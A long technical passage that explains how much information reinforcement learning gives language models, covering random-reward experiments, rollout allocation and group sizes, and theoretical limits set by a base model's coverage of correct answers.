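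The experiment was too small to establish that. Each run had 100 steps of 16 rollouts, so the answer scores contained at most 1,600 bits. The token scores covered at most 2.5 million tokens, and a rank-1 adapter for this model has roughly a million parameters, which could store about 2 million bits. The adapter would have run out of capacity only if the model had learned something new from almost every token. The accuracies also come from only 100 test problems, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

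Thinking Machines has better evidence that optimisation matters. In its reinforcement learning runs on MATH, adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's parameters. Storage can't explain the difference, because attention adapters for Llama-3.1-8B have about a million parameters even at rank 1, more than enough to store 320,000 bits. The amount of information sets a minimum size for the update, but where the trainable parameters are also affects how well training can use them.

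### The case that this training is inefficient

Reinforcement learning provides at most 1 bit of information per 10,000 generated tokens on reasoning problems. On long software tasks, where one attempt may take a million tokens, the limit falls to 1 bit per million. Oxford AIGI estimates that an hour of reinforcement learning provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as an hour of pretraining.

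Scores carry little information when success is rare, so a model receives the least information when it has the most to learn. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts must improve its success rate tenfold four times to succeed once in ten. Scores carry a substantial fraction of a bit only near the end of that improvement, so most of it has to come from pretraining.

One reply is that the few bits all concern the task. Most of the information in a text is about its exact wording, which matters little for solving a problem. Morris and colleagues make a similar argument to explain why supervised training needs larger updates. A worked solution doesn't show which of its features made it correct, so the model has to fit the phrasing and layout along with the reasoning. A score is correlated only with features that affect success. The effects of the other features cancel out, but only over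 many rollouts, because each update applies to the whole rollout.

The 13-parameter result supports this reply for school mathematics. If those parameters' 208 bits can produce most of the improvement, a rate of 1 bit per 10,000 tokens is slow but enough. The result doesn't refute the argument about compute, because the run had to generate 90,000 answers to find those bits. The run also started from a model that already solved most GSM8K problems.

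Oxford AIGI acknowledges that its figures are upper bounds and that much of the information in internet text has little value. It argues that reinforcement learning succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. It expects the drawback to be a loss of breadth, with fewer unplanned improvements in areas that developers did not train. The experiments above cannot test this prediction because they use mathematics for both training and evaluation.

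### Rewards decided by a coin toss

If the model already has most of the abilities it needs, some of the improvement may not require any information from the reward. Researchers can test this by replacing the checker with a coin toss. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove that such a reward carries no information about which answers are correct. Suppose two runs start from the same model and use the same random numbers and coin tosses, but the correct answer to the toy question is 408 in one and 398 in the other. Neither run uses the correct answer, so both produce the same rollouts, updates and final model. Any improvement must come from abilities the model already had, from the prompts or from a bias in the algorithm.

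Without such a bias, the updates from random rewards average to zero and the policy drifts. Drift can still raise average accuracy, because a model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain more than 80.

Mao and colleagues took published checkpoints from successive stages of OLMo-2 7B's training and trained them further on synthetic arithmetic problems. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by 0.4 points on average and random rewards by 0.5. At the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, correct rewards added 79.5 points to a starting accuracy of 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3. The information in the rewards therefore contributed about 75 points at that stage.

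The developers then began mid-training, a stage with a curated mixture of high-quality and task-focused text. After only 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points to a starting accuracy of 13.5%. Most of that gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The effect was also erratic across twelve mid-training checkpoints. The average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. Random rewards had little effect on any checkpoint of the smaller SmolLM2-1.7B, while OLMo-3 7B showed large gains later in its mid-training than OLMo-2 did.

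The paper also reports its best runs, but the averages are more informative here. Picking the best of sixteen runs requires knowing the correct answers, and that choice can add as many as 4 bits of information about the target.

A further experiment showed that the starting model matters even when the training data are identical. Mao and colleagues stored rollouts with random rewards and trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on them, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training. When both were trained on the later checkpoint's rollouts, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. On the earlier checkpoint's rollouts, they gained 4.5 and 0.6 points respectively.

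The prompts matter too, even when they contain no problem to solve. The researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. In its best run, a later mid-training checkpoint's score rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no evaluation went above 23%. Since the prompts contained no arithmetic, the successful runs probably strengthened the model's existing general approach to maths problems.

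### The dispute over clipping

Random rewards first attracted attention when Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen-Math models with rewards decided by coin toss and obtained large gains on the MATH500 test, according to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). Several other model families did not show similar gains, and base Llama models got worse. Shao's team attributed the gains to clipping. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 60% can rise to 72% before clipping sets its gradient to zero, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Over many random updates, this might favour responses that were already likely, which would raise accuracy if those responses tend to be correct.

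Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with and without clipping. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Clipping also affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That comparison is weaker evidence than the training runs, because the ordinary part averages zero under random rewards, while a small bias from clipping could accumulate.

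The policy's entropy, which measures its variety, fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, though accuracy could improve in either case. Clipping also kept some runs stable. Without it, a Llama model previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved from 65.6% to 76.6% accuracy within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply.

Chen and colleagues propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most rollouts are correct. They define damage as the advantage that correct rollouts lose when coin tosses replace the checker. In a group of G rollouts with c correct, the average damage is

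$$\mathbb{E}[\text{damage}] = \frac{c\,(G-c)}{G}$$

This is also the total advantage that the correct rollouts would have received from an accurate checker, so random rewards leave them with no advantage on average. The formula can help explain why training is steadier when nearly all rollouts are correct, but it doesn't explain why accuracy should rise. It is also symmetric, so the damage is the same for a group with two correct rollouts out of sixteen as for one with fourteen. The number of correct rollouts also can't explain why the two OLMo-2 checkpoints responded so differently to identical data.

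Models may also have seen the test problems in pretraining, and training on random rewards may have helped them recall the answers. Chen and colleagues argue against this explanation because the distilled Llama model improved too, but its parent models also show signs of having seen MATH500. The OLMo-2 gains are stronger evidence against it because Mao and colleagues generated their arithmetic problems synthetically. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues found no consistent improvement in their own runs and attribute the reported gains to algorithmic heuristics and flaws in evaluation.

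### Recovering a trained model from its rollouts

Random rewards remove the information in the scores but keep the rest of the training loop. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems for 1,000 steps in a normal run with correct scores, and stored every rollout. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model to predict the stored text, with one update per batch in the original order. This copy received no rewards and trained on correct and incorrect responses alike.

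The copy followed the original run's learning curve closely, with average gaps of between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and logic puzzles. Batch order mattered a great deal. With the batches reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as the copy reached the earliest rollouts.

Repeated training on the final batch alone, which held 4,096 rollouts or 0.1% of the total, produced a model that scored within one percentage point of the final model on each of three benchmarks. One of these was a set of logic puzzles on which the base model had scored 71.9 points below the final model. With a smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, it took the last 50 batches to come equally close on GSM8K.

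These results are consistent with the proof that all new information about the target comes from the scores, because the proof applies to an observer who already knows the training history. The fresh copy doesn't have that history. Hundreds of rounds of scores had shaped the policy that produced the late rollouts, so their text contains information about the target that the copy lacks. Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into finding a better distribution of responses, and that learning this distribution from samples takes comparatively little computation.

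Replaying the original reinforcement learning updates worked much worse, even with the stored scores. Accuracy rose briefly and then fell almost to zero by step 100. In the original run, the baseline's contribution to the update averages zero because the policy trains on its own samples. Once small numerical differences separate the copy π̂ from the policy π that wrote the rollouts, this is no longer true. For a prompt with pass rate p, the replayed update follows the gradient of

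$$p\,\big[\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)-\text{KL}(\pi^{+}\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big]$$

where π⁺ is the distribution of π's correct responses. The second term pulls the copy towards correct responses, but the first pushes it away from π, so the gap between them can grow with each update. Training on the text alone pulls the copy towards π instead. Correcting for the difference in token probabilities kept the replay on track until about step 600, when it too dropped sharply.

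The success of text replay complicates the claim that supervised training needs much larger updates than reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues note that their supervised runs used existing answers and that training on a model's own outputs might give different results. Sheng and colleagues show that supervised training on such outputs can match reinforcement learning, but they did not test it with updates of only a few parameters. Supervised training of 13 parameters on late rollouts could show whether the larger updates were needed because of the supervised method or the text it used.

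## Choosing prompts and the number of rollouts

Generating rollouts takes up most of the time in a typical run, and many of them produce no update from their rewards because every rollout in their group passes or every one fails. The least compute-intensive way to learn faster is therefore to generate rollouts for prompts whose outcome is uncertain.

### How often all the scores agree

A group is uniform if all its scores are equal. For G independent rollouts with pass rate p, this happens with probability

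$$\Pr(\text{uniform}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The first term is the chance that every rollout is correct, and the second is the chance that every rollout is wrong.

| Pass rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 | G = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% | about 0 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 98% | 94% | 60% |

The same figures apply to pass rates of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. Zhu and colleagues prove that uniform groups are rarest at a pass rate of 0.5, which is also where a single score carries the most information.

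Real prompts are often far from that point. When Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems, 51.3% of the baseline's groups of eight were uniform. The team had already removed the problems that the starting model solved at least 75% of the time.

### Five million tokens, spent three ways

Suppose a training step is limited to 5.12 million tokens, enough for 512 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each. The program can use them on many prompts or on many attempts at a few prompts. The table gives the expected number of mixed groups, meaning groups with at least one success and one failure.

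| Split | Mixed groups at p = 0.1 | Mixed groups at p = 0.01 | Tokens in uniform groups at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 prompts × 8 rollouts | 36.5 | 4.9 | 4.7 million |
| 8 prompts × 64 rollouts | 8.0 | 3.8 | 2.7 million |
| 1 prompt × 512 rollouts | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.03 million |

Larger groups waste fewer tokens, but that alone doesn't justify them, because they also produce fewer mixed groups (those with both correct and incorrect rollouts). At a pass rate of 1%, a budget of 500 rollouts yields about five correct ones however it is split. Nearly every uniform group on such prompts contains only failures, so small groups lose almost no successes, and they spread the five successes over more problems.

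The mean of a large group is also a more accurate baseline, and the group can contain several different solutions to the same problem. Under GRPO, large groups also give hard prompts more weight. At a pass rate of 1%, the multiplier σ in the update on a prompt averages 0.026 with eight rollouts and 0.067 with 64. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average multiplier hardly depends on group size.

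This example assumes every prompt has the same pass rate, but pass rates vary across a real prompt set, so finding the prompts with uncertain outcomes can help more than changing the group size for all of them.

### Discarding uniform groups and resampling

The simplest approach is to generate groups and keep only those that contain both correct and incorrect responses. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this dynamic sampling. It reports that the share of prompts the policy always solves keeps rising during training, so a batch of fixed size contains fewer useful groups and its average gradient becomes noisier.

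Their program draws a batch of prompts, samples 16 rollouts for each and scores them. It discards the uniform groups and puts the rest in a buffer. It repeats this with more prompts until the buffer holds at least 512 groups, then computes advantages and makes 16 gradient updates.

Adding dynamic sampling raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 42% to 50%. Four earlier changes, including a looser upper clipping limit, had together raised the score from 30% with plain GRPO to 42%. Yu and colleagues added dynamic sampling last, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would add to plain GRPO. They report that total training time hardly changed, because the run needed fewer steps. Extra prompts also add little delay in a system that waits for every rollout to finish, because the longest responses account for most of the generation time.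 Yu and colleagues don't give GPU-hours for the comparison.

The extra generation can be considerable. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a baseline run with groups of 16 in which 41% of rollouts passed the filter, so the program generated about 2.4 rollouts for each one it trained on.

Filtering preserves the average direction of the reward-driven update, because the discarded groups would have contributed zero. It replaces them with additional mixed groups, which reduces the noise. However, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling hindered further improvement once accuracy had peaked, at around step 75. It attributes this to the filter removing correct responses and leaving only inferior ones to compare. That explanation doesn't fit the procedure in *DAPO*, which keeps or discards each group as a whole. Full batches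 of useful groups may instead have made the model overfit sooner.

### Steering groups towards an even split

A mixed group can still be lopsided. Zhu and colleagues use part of an earlier rollout to make a prompt easier or harder, so that new attempts succeed about half the time. Their program samples groups of eight and treats them according to the number of correct rollouts:

- **0 or 8 correct:** it discards the group.
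- **3, 4 or 5 correct:** it trains on the group as usual.
- **1 or 2 correct:** it trains on the group, then saves the opening of a correct rollout and samples eight new continuations from that point.
- **6 or 7 correct:** it trains on the group, then does the same with the opening of a wrong rollout, which the policy has to recover from.

For a coding agent, the program reruns the saved actions to restore the state of the files and tools. The training loss excludes the replayed tokens, so the policy learns only from the text it has just generated.

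Each opening initially covers half of the saved rollout, and a controller then adjusts its length. The controller keeps a running average of the new pass rate for each kind of group, those that had 1, 2, 6 or 7 correct rollouts. When an average leaves the range from 47% to 53%, the controller lengthens or shortens the openings for that kind of group by 5% of the rollout, then waits five updates. In the 4B run, openings for groups with one success had grown to 90% of the rollout by step 110.

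Zhu and colleagues tested the method on AIME 2025 and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The baseline used the same optimiser settings, hardware and group size. The last two columns show how long each run took to come within evaluation noise of the baseline's peak score.

| Model and test | Baseline peak | Peak with steering | Baseline hours | Hours with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
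| Qwen3-14B, SWE-bench Verified | 27.4% | 29.5% | 133.1 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, SWE-bench Verified | 42.6% | 42.2% | 268.0 | 172.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 67.9% | 45.4 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 66.5% | 66.2% | 49.5 | 29.5 |

The software runs used 32 B200 GPUs, the 8B run used 32 A800s and the 4B run used 16 A800s. The gain is mostly in speed, since only the 14B model reached a clearly higher peak. The paper's reported leads of 4.7 to 10.8 percentage points compare the steered model at its peak with a baseline that had not yet reached its own peak.

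The baseline discarded uniform groups without replacing them, which left an average of 26 out of 64 groups in each batch of the 14B run. The experiments therefore don't show whether steering is better than dynamic sampling.

Most of the speedup came from making easy prompts harder. On the 4B model, the baseline took 211 steps to reach its best training score, and the full method took 110. When the controller helped only with hard prompts, the run took 186 steps. With fixed half-length openings, it took 131 steps, even though each batch had slightly more mixed groups than with the full method. The number of mixed groups therefore doesn't explain all of the gain.

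The controller brings the average pass rate to its target, but not the pass rate of each prompt. After steering, 26.8% of the new groups were still uniform, compared with the 0.8% expected if every prompt had a pass rate of 50%. Steering also changes which part of a rollout the policy trains on. When the opening covers 90% of a correct rollout, the policy trains only on the last tenth, which may not be where it usually makes its mistakes.

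### Allocating rollouts by estimated uncertainty

Resampling reveals that a group is uniform only after the program has generated its rollouts. The program can avoid some of that computation by using a prompt's earlier scores to set how many rollouts it gets next. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates the problem with a fixed group size of eight, which may produce only failures on a hard question and is more than an easy question needs.

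Zong, Wang and Jiang (2026), in *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training*, allocate rollouts according to p(1 − p), the variance of a right-or-wrong score, which peaks at p = 0.5 just as the score's entropy does. The true pass rate is unknown, so their method, CERO, keeps a probability distribution over it. With a equal to one plus the number of past successes and b equal to one plus the number of past failures, the expected variance is

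$$q=\frac{ab}{(a+b)(a+b+1)}$$

An untried prompt has q = 0.167. After eight rollouts, q rises to 0.227 if four succeed and to 0.191 if two succeed, but drops to 0.082 if none or all succeed.

CERO calculates the value of further rollouts on a prompt from q and lowers it as the prompt accumulates attempts, so that a few prompts can't use up the whole budget. In each pass through the data, it compares this value with a single threshold for all prompts. Prompts whose value is above the threshold get 16 rollouts, and the rest get none. The threshold rises when the run is using rollouts too quickly to average eight per prompt, and falls when it is using them too slowly.

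Zong and colleagues trained four models for 500 steps each, which took about 90 to 200 H800 GPU-hours per model. CERO's average accuracy on four competition tests was higher than ordinary GRPO's by 4.8 points for a distilled 1.5B model, 6.0 for Qwen3-4B-Base, 3.3 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 1.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They state that CERO did better in every comparison, but their results table shows GRPO ahead in one of the sixteen. Three of the tests have only 30 problems each, so the size of the gains is uncertain. They also tuned the allocation rule separately for each model.

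If each prompt's usefulness stays fixed, CERO's shortfall from the best possible allocation provably grows no faster than the square root of the number of passes. In practice, training changes how useful each prompt is.

Training on only some of the generated rollouts also saves time, because it reduces gradient computation. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that training on an average of 4.6 rollouts per prompt gave a wall-clock speedup of about 50% over GRPO with 16. For some prompts with no correct rollout so far, its method samples until it gets one, then trains on it and one incorrect rollout.

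### Group sizes from 4 to 2,048

The total number of rollouts in a run is the number of prompts per batch times the group size times the number of steps. If that total is fixed, a larger group means fewer prompts per batch or fewer steps. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on three models, using about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours.

Small groups improved quickly and then levelled off, while larger groups kept improving for longer, so the best group size grew with the budget. On problems that the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, groups of 512 rollouts were best at the largest budgets, and larger groups, up to 2,048, brought no further gain. On problems with a starting pass rate of at most 6.25%, the best size levelled off sooner. Extra rollouts mainly made the model more reliable on the easier problems and helped it find rare solutions on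 the harder ones. When hardware limits the batch size, Cheng and colleagues recommend more prompts for a short run and larger groups for a long one.

*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) argues from theory that the best group size depends on the data and the model but not on the budget. In its tests on MATH with group sizes from 4 to 128, the best size was mostly 64 but rose to 128 at larger budgets. The paper suggests that the finite number of prompts caused the shift. When the prompt set is small, a large budget has to go into repeated attempts at the same problems, which could also explain part of the growth that Cheng and colleagues measured.

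Comparisons with an equal number of updates favour large groups, because each update uses more rollouts. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared groups of 4 and 16 over 8,000 updates, with the larger groups using four times as many training rollouts. With the larger groups, average accuracy on one attempt rose only from 46.5% to 46.9%, and the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts rose from 73.2% to 75.1%.

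Liu and colleagues tested a much bigger change in the number of rollouts. They took a 1.5B model that had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps at 16 rollouts per prompt, and continued training it with either 16 or 512 rollouts per prompt. Both runs used dynamic sampling on 64 H100 GPUs.

| Run | Hours | Rollouts generated | Maths | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
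| 16 per prompt | 133.8 | 10.4 million | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 per prompt | 98.1 | 11.2 million | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 per prompt | 173.8 | 20.0 million | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The larger groups did better in less time, but only slightly. After about 140 hours of training each, they scored an average of 0.33 percentage points higher on more than 10,000 test problems.

The runs differed in more than group size. The run with 512 rollouts per prompt used 128 prompts per step, while the run with 16 rollouts used 512, so its batches were eight times as large. Its learning rate was also about 2.8 times as high. It generated 72.4 rollouts per second, compared with 36.5 for the smaller group size, probably in part because larger batches use a GPU more fully. Liu and colleagues tested no group sizes between 16 and 512, so their results don't show where the gains level off.

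Raising the group size to 512 increased the share of rollouts kept after filtering from 41% to 62%. Even when a prompt's pass rate is 1% or 99%, a group of 512 rollouts is uniform (all correct or all incorrect) only 0.6% of the time. Nearly all the remaining uniform groups must therefore have come from prompts that the policy solved less than 1% or more than 99% of the time.

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for large groups. When an update makes the sampled correct answers more likely, the extra probability comes from all other answers, including correct ones that were not sampled. An answer with a 1% chance of being sampled each time is absent from 85% of groups of 16 and 0.6% of groups of 512. In a simplified model of a single update, they prove that the possible loss from unsampled correct answers shrinks as the group grows.

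### Drift and neglected prompts

Any rule for choosing prompts can shift training away from the mixture the developer wanted. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling with a fixed group size discards most hard prompts and biases training towards medium-difficulty ones. Batches do fill up with these, but the rare successes on hard prompts receive large advantages. If the program only subtracts the group mean from each reward, the expected update on every prompt still follows the gradient of its pass rate, even when that rate is low.

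Hard prompts rarely contribute to training. With eight rollouts per pass through the data, a prompt with a 1% pass rate has a 45% chance of contributing nothing in ten passes. *Reinforce-Ada* therefore gives harder prompts more rollouts. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps the group size fixed and increases the advantage of correct rollouts on hard prompts, which gives each success more weight without making the first one come sooner.

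CERO instead moves rollouts away from hard prompts. q for a new prompt falls from 0.167 to 0.050 after its first 16 rollouts all fail. Old results stay in the count, so q can remain low after training on other problems has made a hard prompt solvable, or when the policy can no longer solve a prompt it once solved every time.

*Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the drift by comparing each prompt's gradient with the gradient on the target distribution, the mixture of problems the developer cares about. It gives more rollouts to the prompts that most influence what it samples next. But it also reduces the share given to prompts that repeatedly produce uniform groups, so a relevant problem can still lose its rollouts because it is hard.

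How many rollouts to give hard prompts depends on what the developer wants from the run. At a pass rate of 50%, one success takes two rollouts on average. At 1% it takes 100 rollouts, or a million tokens in the example above. At one in a million it would take ten billion tokens, and reallocating rollouts would no longer be practical.

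## When the model almost never samples a correct answer

Every method of allocating rollouts depends on some of them succeeding. When almost none do, progress depends on coverage, the probability that the base model already gives to the responses the trained model should produce. The same applies to any behaviour, because a policy can't be rewarded for a behaviour it doesn't sample.

### Coverage and the cost of waiting

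Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, compare the base model π_ref with the ideal policy π\*, the one that scores highest on the KL-penalised objective. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the probabilities that the two give to any response:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,\,y}\ \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

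Despite the name, a high coefficient means poor coverage. If the ideal policy were the toy policy's late stage, which puts 96% on 408, the coefficient would be 0.96/0.25 = 3.84. If the base model gave 408 a probability of one in a million instead of 0.25, the coefficient would be 960,000. The coefficient is roughly the number of responses a program has to draw from the base model to get a high-scoring one.

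Most training programs explore passively, which means that they sample from the current policy and wait for rewards. Foster and colleagues cite an earlier result for online DPO, a passive method that trains the policy directly on scored pairs of its own responses. The number of scores it needs is at least on the order of

$$\min\{C_{\text{cov}},\ e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\}$$

where R_max is the largest possible reward and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. The exponential appears because the penalty never lets the ideal policy raise a response's probability by more than that factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the β of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, it is about 72 billion, so coverage is usually the smaller of the two.

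### Fewer scores, but as many samples

Active exploration means choosing responses for what their scores would reveal. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), existing methods for doing this in preference training all essentially add an exploration bonus to the training objective. XPO, for example, adds one to online DPO. Ignoring constants and logarithms, XPO needs at most d²/ε² scores, where d is the number of features that describe a response and ε is the acceptable shortfall from the ideal policy. With ten features and a shortfall of 0.1, that is 10,000 scores, even if the coverage coefficient is a trillion.

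This is possible because Foster and colleagues assume that differences in reward are linear in the features. Each score then provides information about the same d unknown weights, and enough well-chosen scores predict the reward of an unseen response.

An algorithm that knows what a good response looks like must still find one. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm that can only sample from the model must draw a number of samples that grows with the coverage coefficient, up to a cap that is again exponential in 1/β. The only exception is an algorithm that requests about as many scores as there are possible responses. Their proof uses a prompt with one hidden good response. The algorithm can sample from the base model until the response appears, or try other settings of the weights until one makes the response likely. The number of settings it must try grows exponentially with the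 number of features.

XPO's exploration bonus also makes the objective non-convex, and nobody knew whether a program could optimise it in a reasonable time. Foster and colleagues show that in the worst case it can't, assuming the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Under the same assumption, a method that explores only with policies from the family it is training can't always keep both the number of scores and the amount of computation low, whatever bonus it uses.

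### How SpannerSampling decides what to score

Foster and colleagues avoid that result with SpannerSampling, a two-phase algorithm that filters the base model's samples instead of training a policy to explore.

In the first phase, it draws pairs of responses to a prompt from the base model and subtracts one response's features from the other's, which gives a difference vector v. It then measures how unfamiliar v is, given the difference vectors u of the pairs it has already scored:

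$$\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{scored pairs}} u\,u^\top$$

If the result exceeds a threshold, the program requests scores for both responses, adds the pair to its collection and moves on to the next prompt. Otherwise it discards the pair and draws another.

Suppose λ is 0.01, the threshold is 0.5 and every difference vector has length 1. The first pair measures 10, so the program scores it. The next three pairs in the same direction measure 1.00, 0.71 and 0.58, and the fifth falls just below 0.5. The program therefore scores only the first four pairs in that direction. A pair in a perpendicular direction still measures 10.

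In the second phase, the program repeats three steps:

- It fits a reward estimate to all the scored pairs by least squares.
- For a new prompt, it draws one response from the base model for comparison. It then keeps drawing until it accepts a second response, with an acceptance probability proportional to e^(estimated advantage/β). If the difference between the two responses is unfamiliar by the test above, it sets the estimated advantage to zero, so that an unreliable estimate can't dominate the choice.
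- It requests scores for both responses and adds them to the data.

The number of answers scored does not depend on coverage, but the number sampled grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient. The extra sampling continues after training, because the final policy is still the base model with a filter. With a coefficient of 960,000, each answer would take on the order of a million drafts. SpannerSampling therefore suits tasks where answers are hard to score, such as those that need expert judgement or a slow proof checker. It would help little in a mathematics run, where checking an answer takes almost no compute compared with generating it.

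Exploring step by step can reduce the number of samples. If the ideal policy doubles the probability of the right choice at each of 100 steps, the coverage coefficient for whole responses is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, but the largest ratio at any one step is 2. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm, and the number of samples it needs depends on the ratio per step. It requires the ideal policy to be a linear model at every step, which a linear reward does not guarantee.

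### The base-model barrier

SpannerSampling needs fewer scores because every score provides information about other responses. But if exactly one response is correct and the checker returns only right or wrong, a failure rules out only the response that failed. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) works out how much training is needed in that case.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu model a response as N tokens from a vocabulary of k, with one correct response per prompt. The policy scores possible next tokens with a weighted sum of fixed features. They assume that, for some weight vector of length 1, the correct next token scores higher than every other token by a margin of at least γ whenever all earlier tokens are correct.

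On prompts where the base model gives the correct response with probability at least α, a policy gradient method that scores one response per prompt can reach an error rate of ε with about 1/(αεγ²) scores, ignoring logarithmic factors. A method that tries the same prompt repeatedly needs only about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² scores. The table shows both counts for an error rate of 1%, without the shared factor of 1/γ².

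| Base model's probability α | One attempt per prompt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 0.000001 | 100 million | about 1 million |

The second method first samples a response from the current policy. If that response is wrong, the method draws more until one passes or it reaches a limit. On average, half of these extra responses come from the base model and half are chosen completely at random. Each search uses about 1/α scores, but the method searches only after the policy makes a mistake, which happens only about 1/γ² times in total. All other prompts need just one score. Up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

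A run trains on many prompts, and α differs between them. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu therefore define the likelihood quantile Q(ε), the probability of a correct response that the base model meets or exceeds on all but its worst fraction ε of prompts. To bring the average error below ε, a run needs about 1/Q(ε) scores rather than 1/α.

Suppose the base model gives the correct response a probability of 1% on nine-tenths of prompts and almost zero on the rest. A run can reach an average error of 15% even if it fails on all of the remaining tenth, so 1/Q is 100. An error of 5% requires success on some of those prompts, where the program can do no better than guess among all kᴺ possible responses. With a vocabulary of k = 32 and responses of N = 128 tokens, there are about 5 × 10¹⁹² of them.

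Better pretraining does not remove the barrier. In the worst case, a base model trained on too few labelled examples to reach an error of ε without reinforcement learning has a likelihood quantile no better than random guessing. A base model trained on clearly more examples already has an error of about ε, so reinforcement learning can improve it only a little.

Process rewards can greatly reduce the number of scores needed. Suppose a checker can report after every token whether the response is correct so far. The program can then try tokens at the first position until one passes, keep it and move on to the second. The number of scores falls from about (kᴺ + 1/ε)/γ² in the worst case to (Nk + 1/ε)/γ². In the example, Nk is 4,096. A good base model reduces the number further, because it depends on the model's probability for the least likely correct token, given that everything before it is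 correct. For a response with 128 tokens at 50% each, that probability is still 50%, although the whole response has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested this on an artificial task with those dimensions. The task had 32 clusters of prompts, and for four of them the base model assigned a probability below 10⁻¹² to the correct response at the cluster's centre. After 4,000 training steps with 1,024 prompts each, outcome rewards had not improved any of the four. Process rewards raised their average probability of a correct response.

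### What the assumptions leave out

Both theoretical papers keep the features fixed and train only a linear layer on top of them. Full fine-tuning also changes the features, so training on easier prompts might make a hard prompt solvable even if the policy has never succeeded on it. The lower bounds are for the worst possible features and don't show how often real problems resemble that case.

Assuming only one correct response also makes the barrier look higher than it often is. A theorem can have many proofs, and a program can be written in many ways, so the relevant α is the total probability of all correct responses. Foster and colleagues allow several good responses, but their lower bound on the number of samples uses an example with only one. The process-reward result depends on an accurate check of every unfinished response, which is rarely available outside artificial tasks.

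### Whether training only sharpens the base model

If real models face a similar barrier, reinforcement learning should make them more reliable on problems they could sometimes solve before training, but should not enable them to solve new ones. Researchers call this sharpening and disagree about whether training does anything more.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, to test whether training adds abilities. If it does, the trained model should still beat the base model when both get many attempts. They compared base and trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and of Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six mathematics benchmarks, with k up to 128 or 1,024. They also tested programming and visual reasoning.

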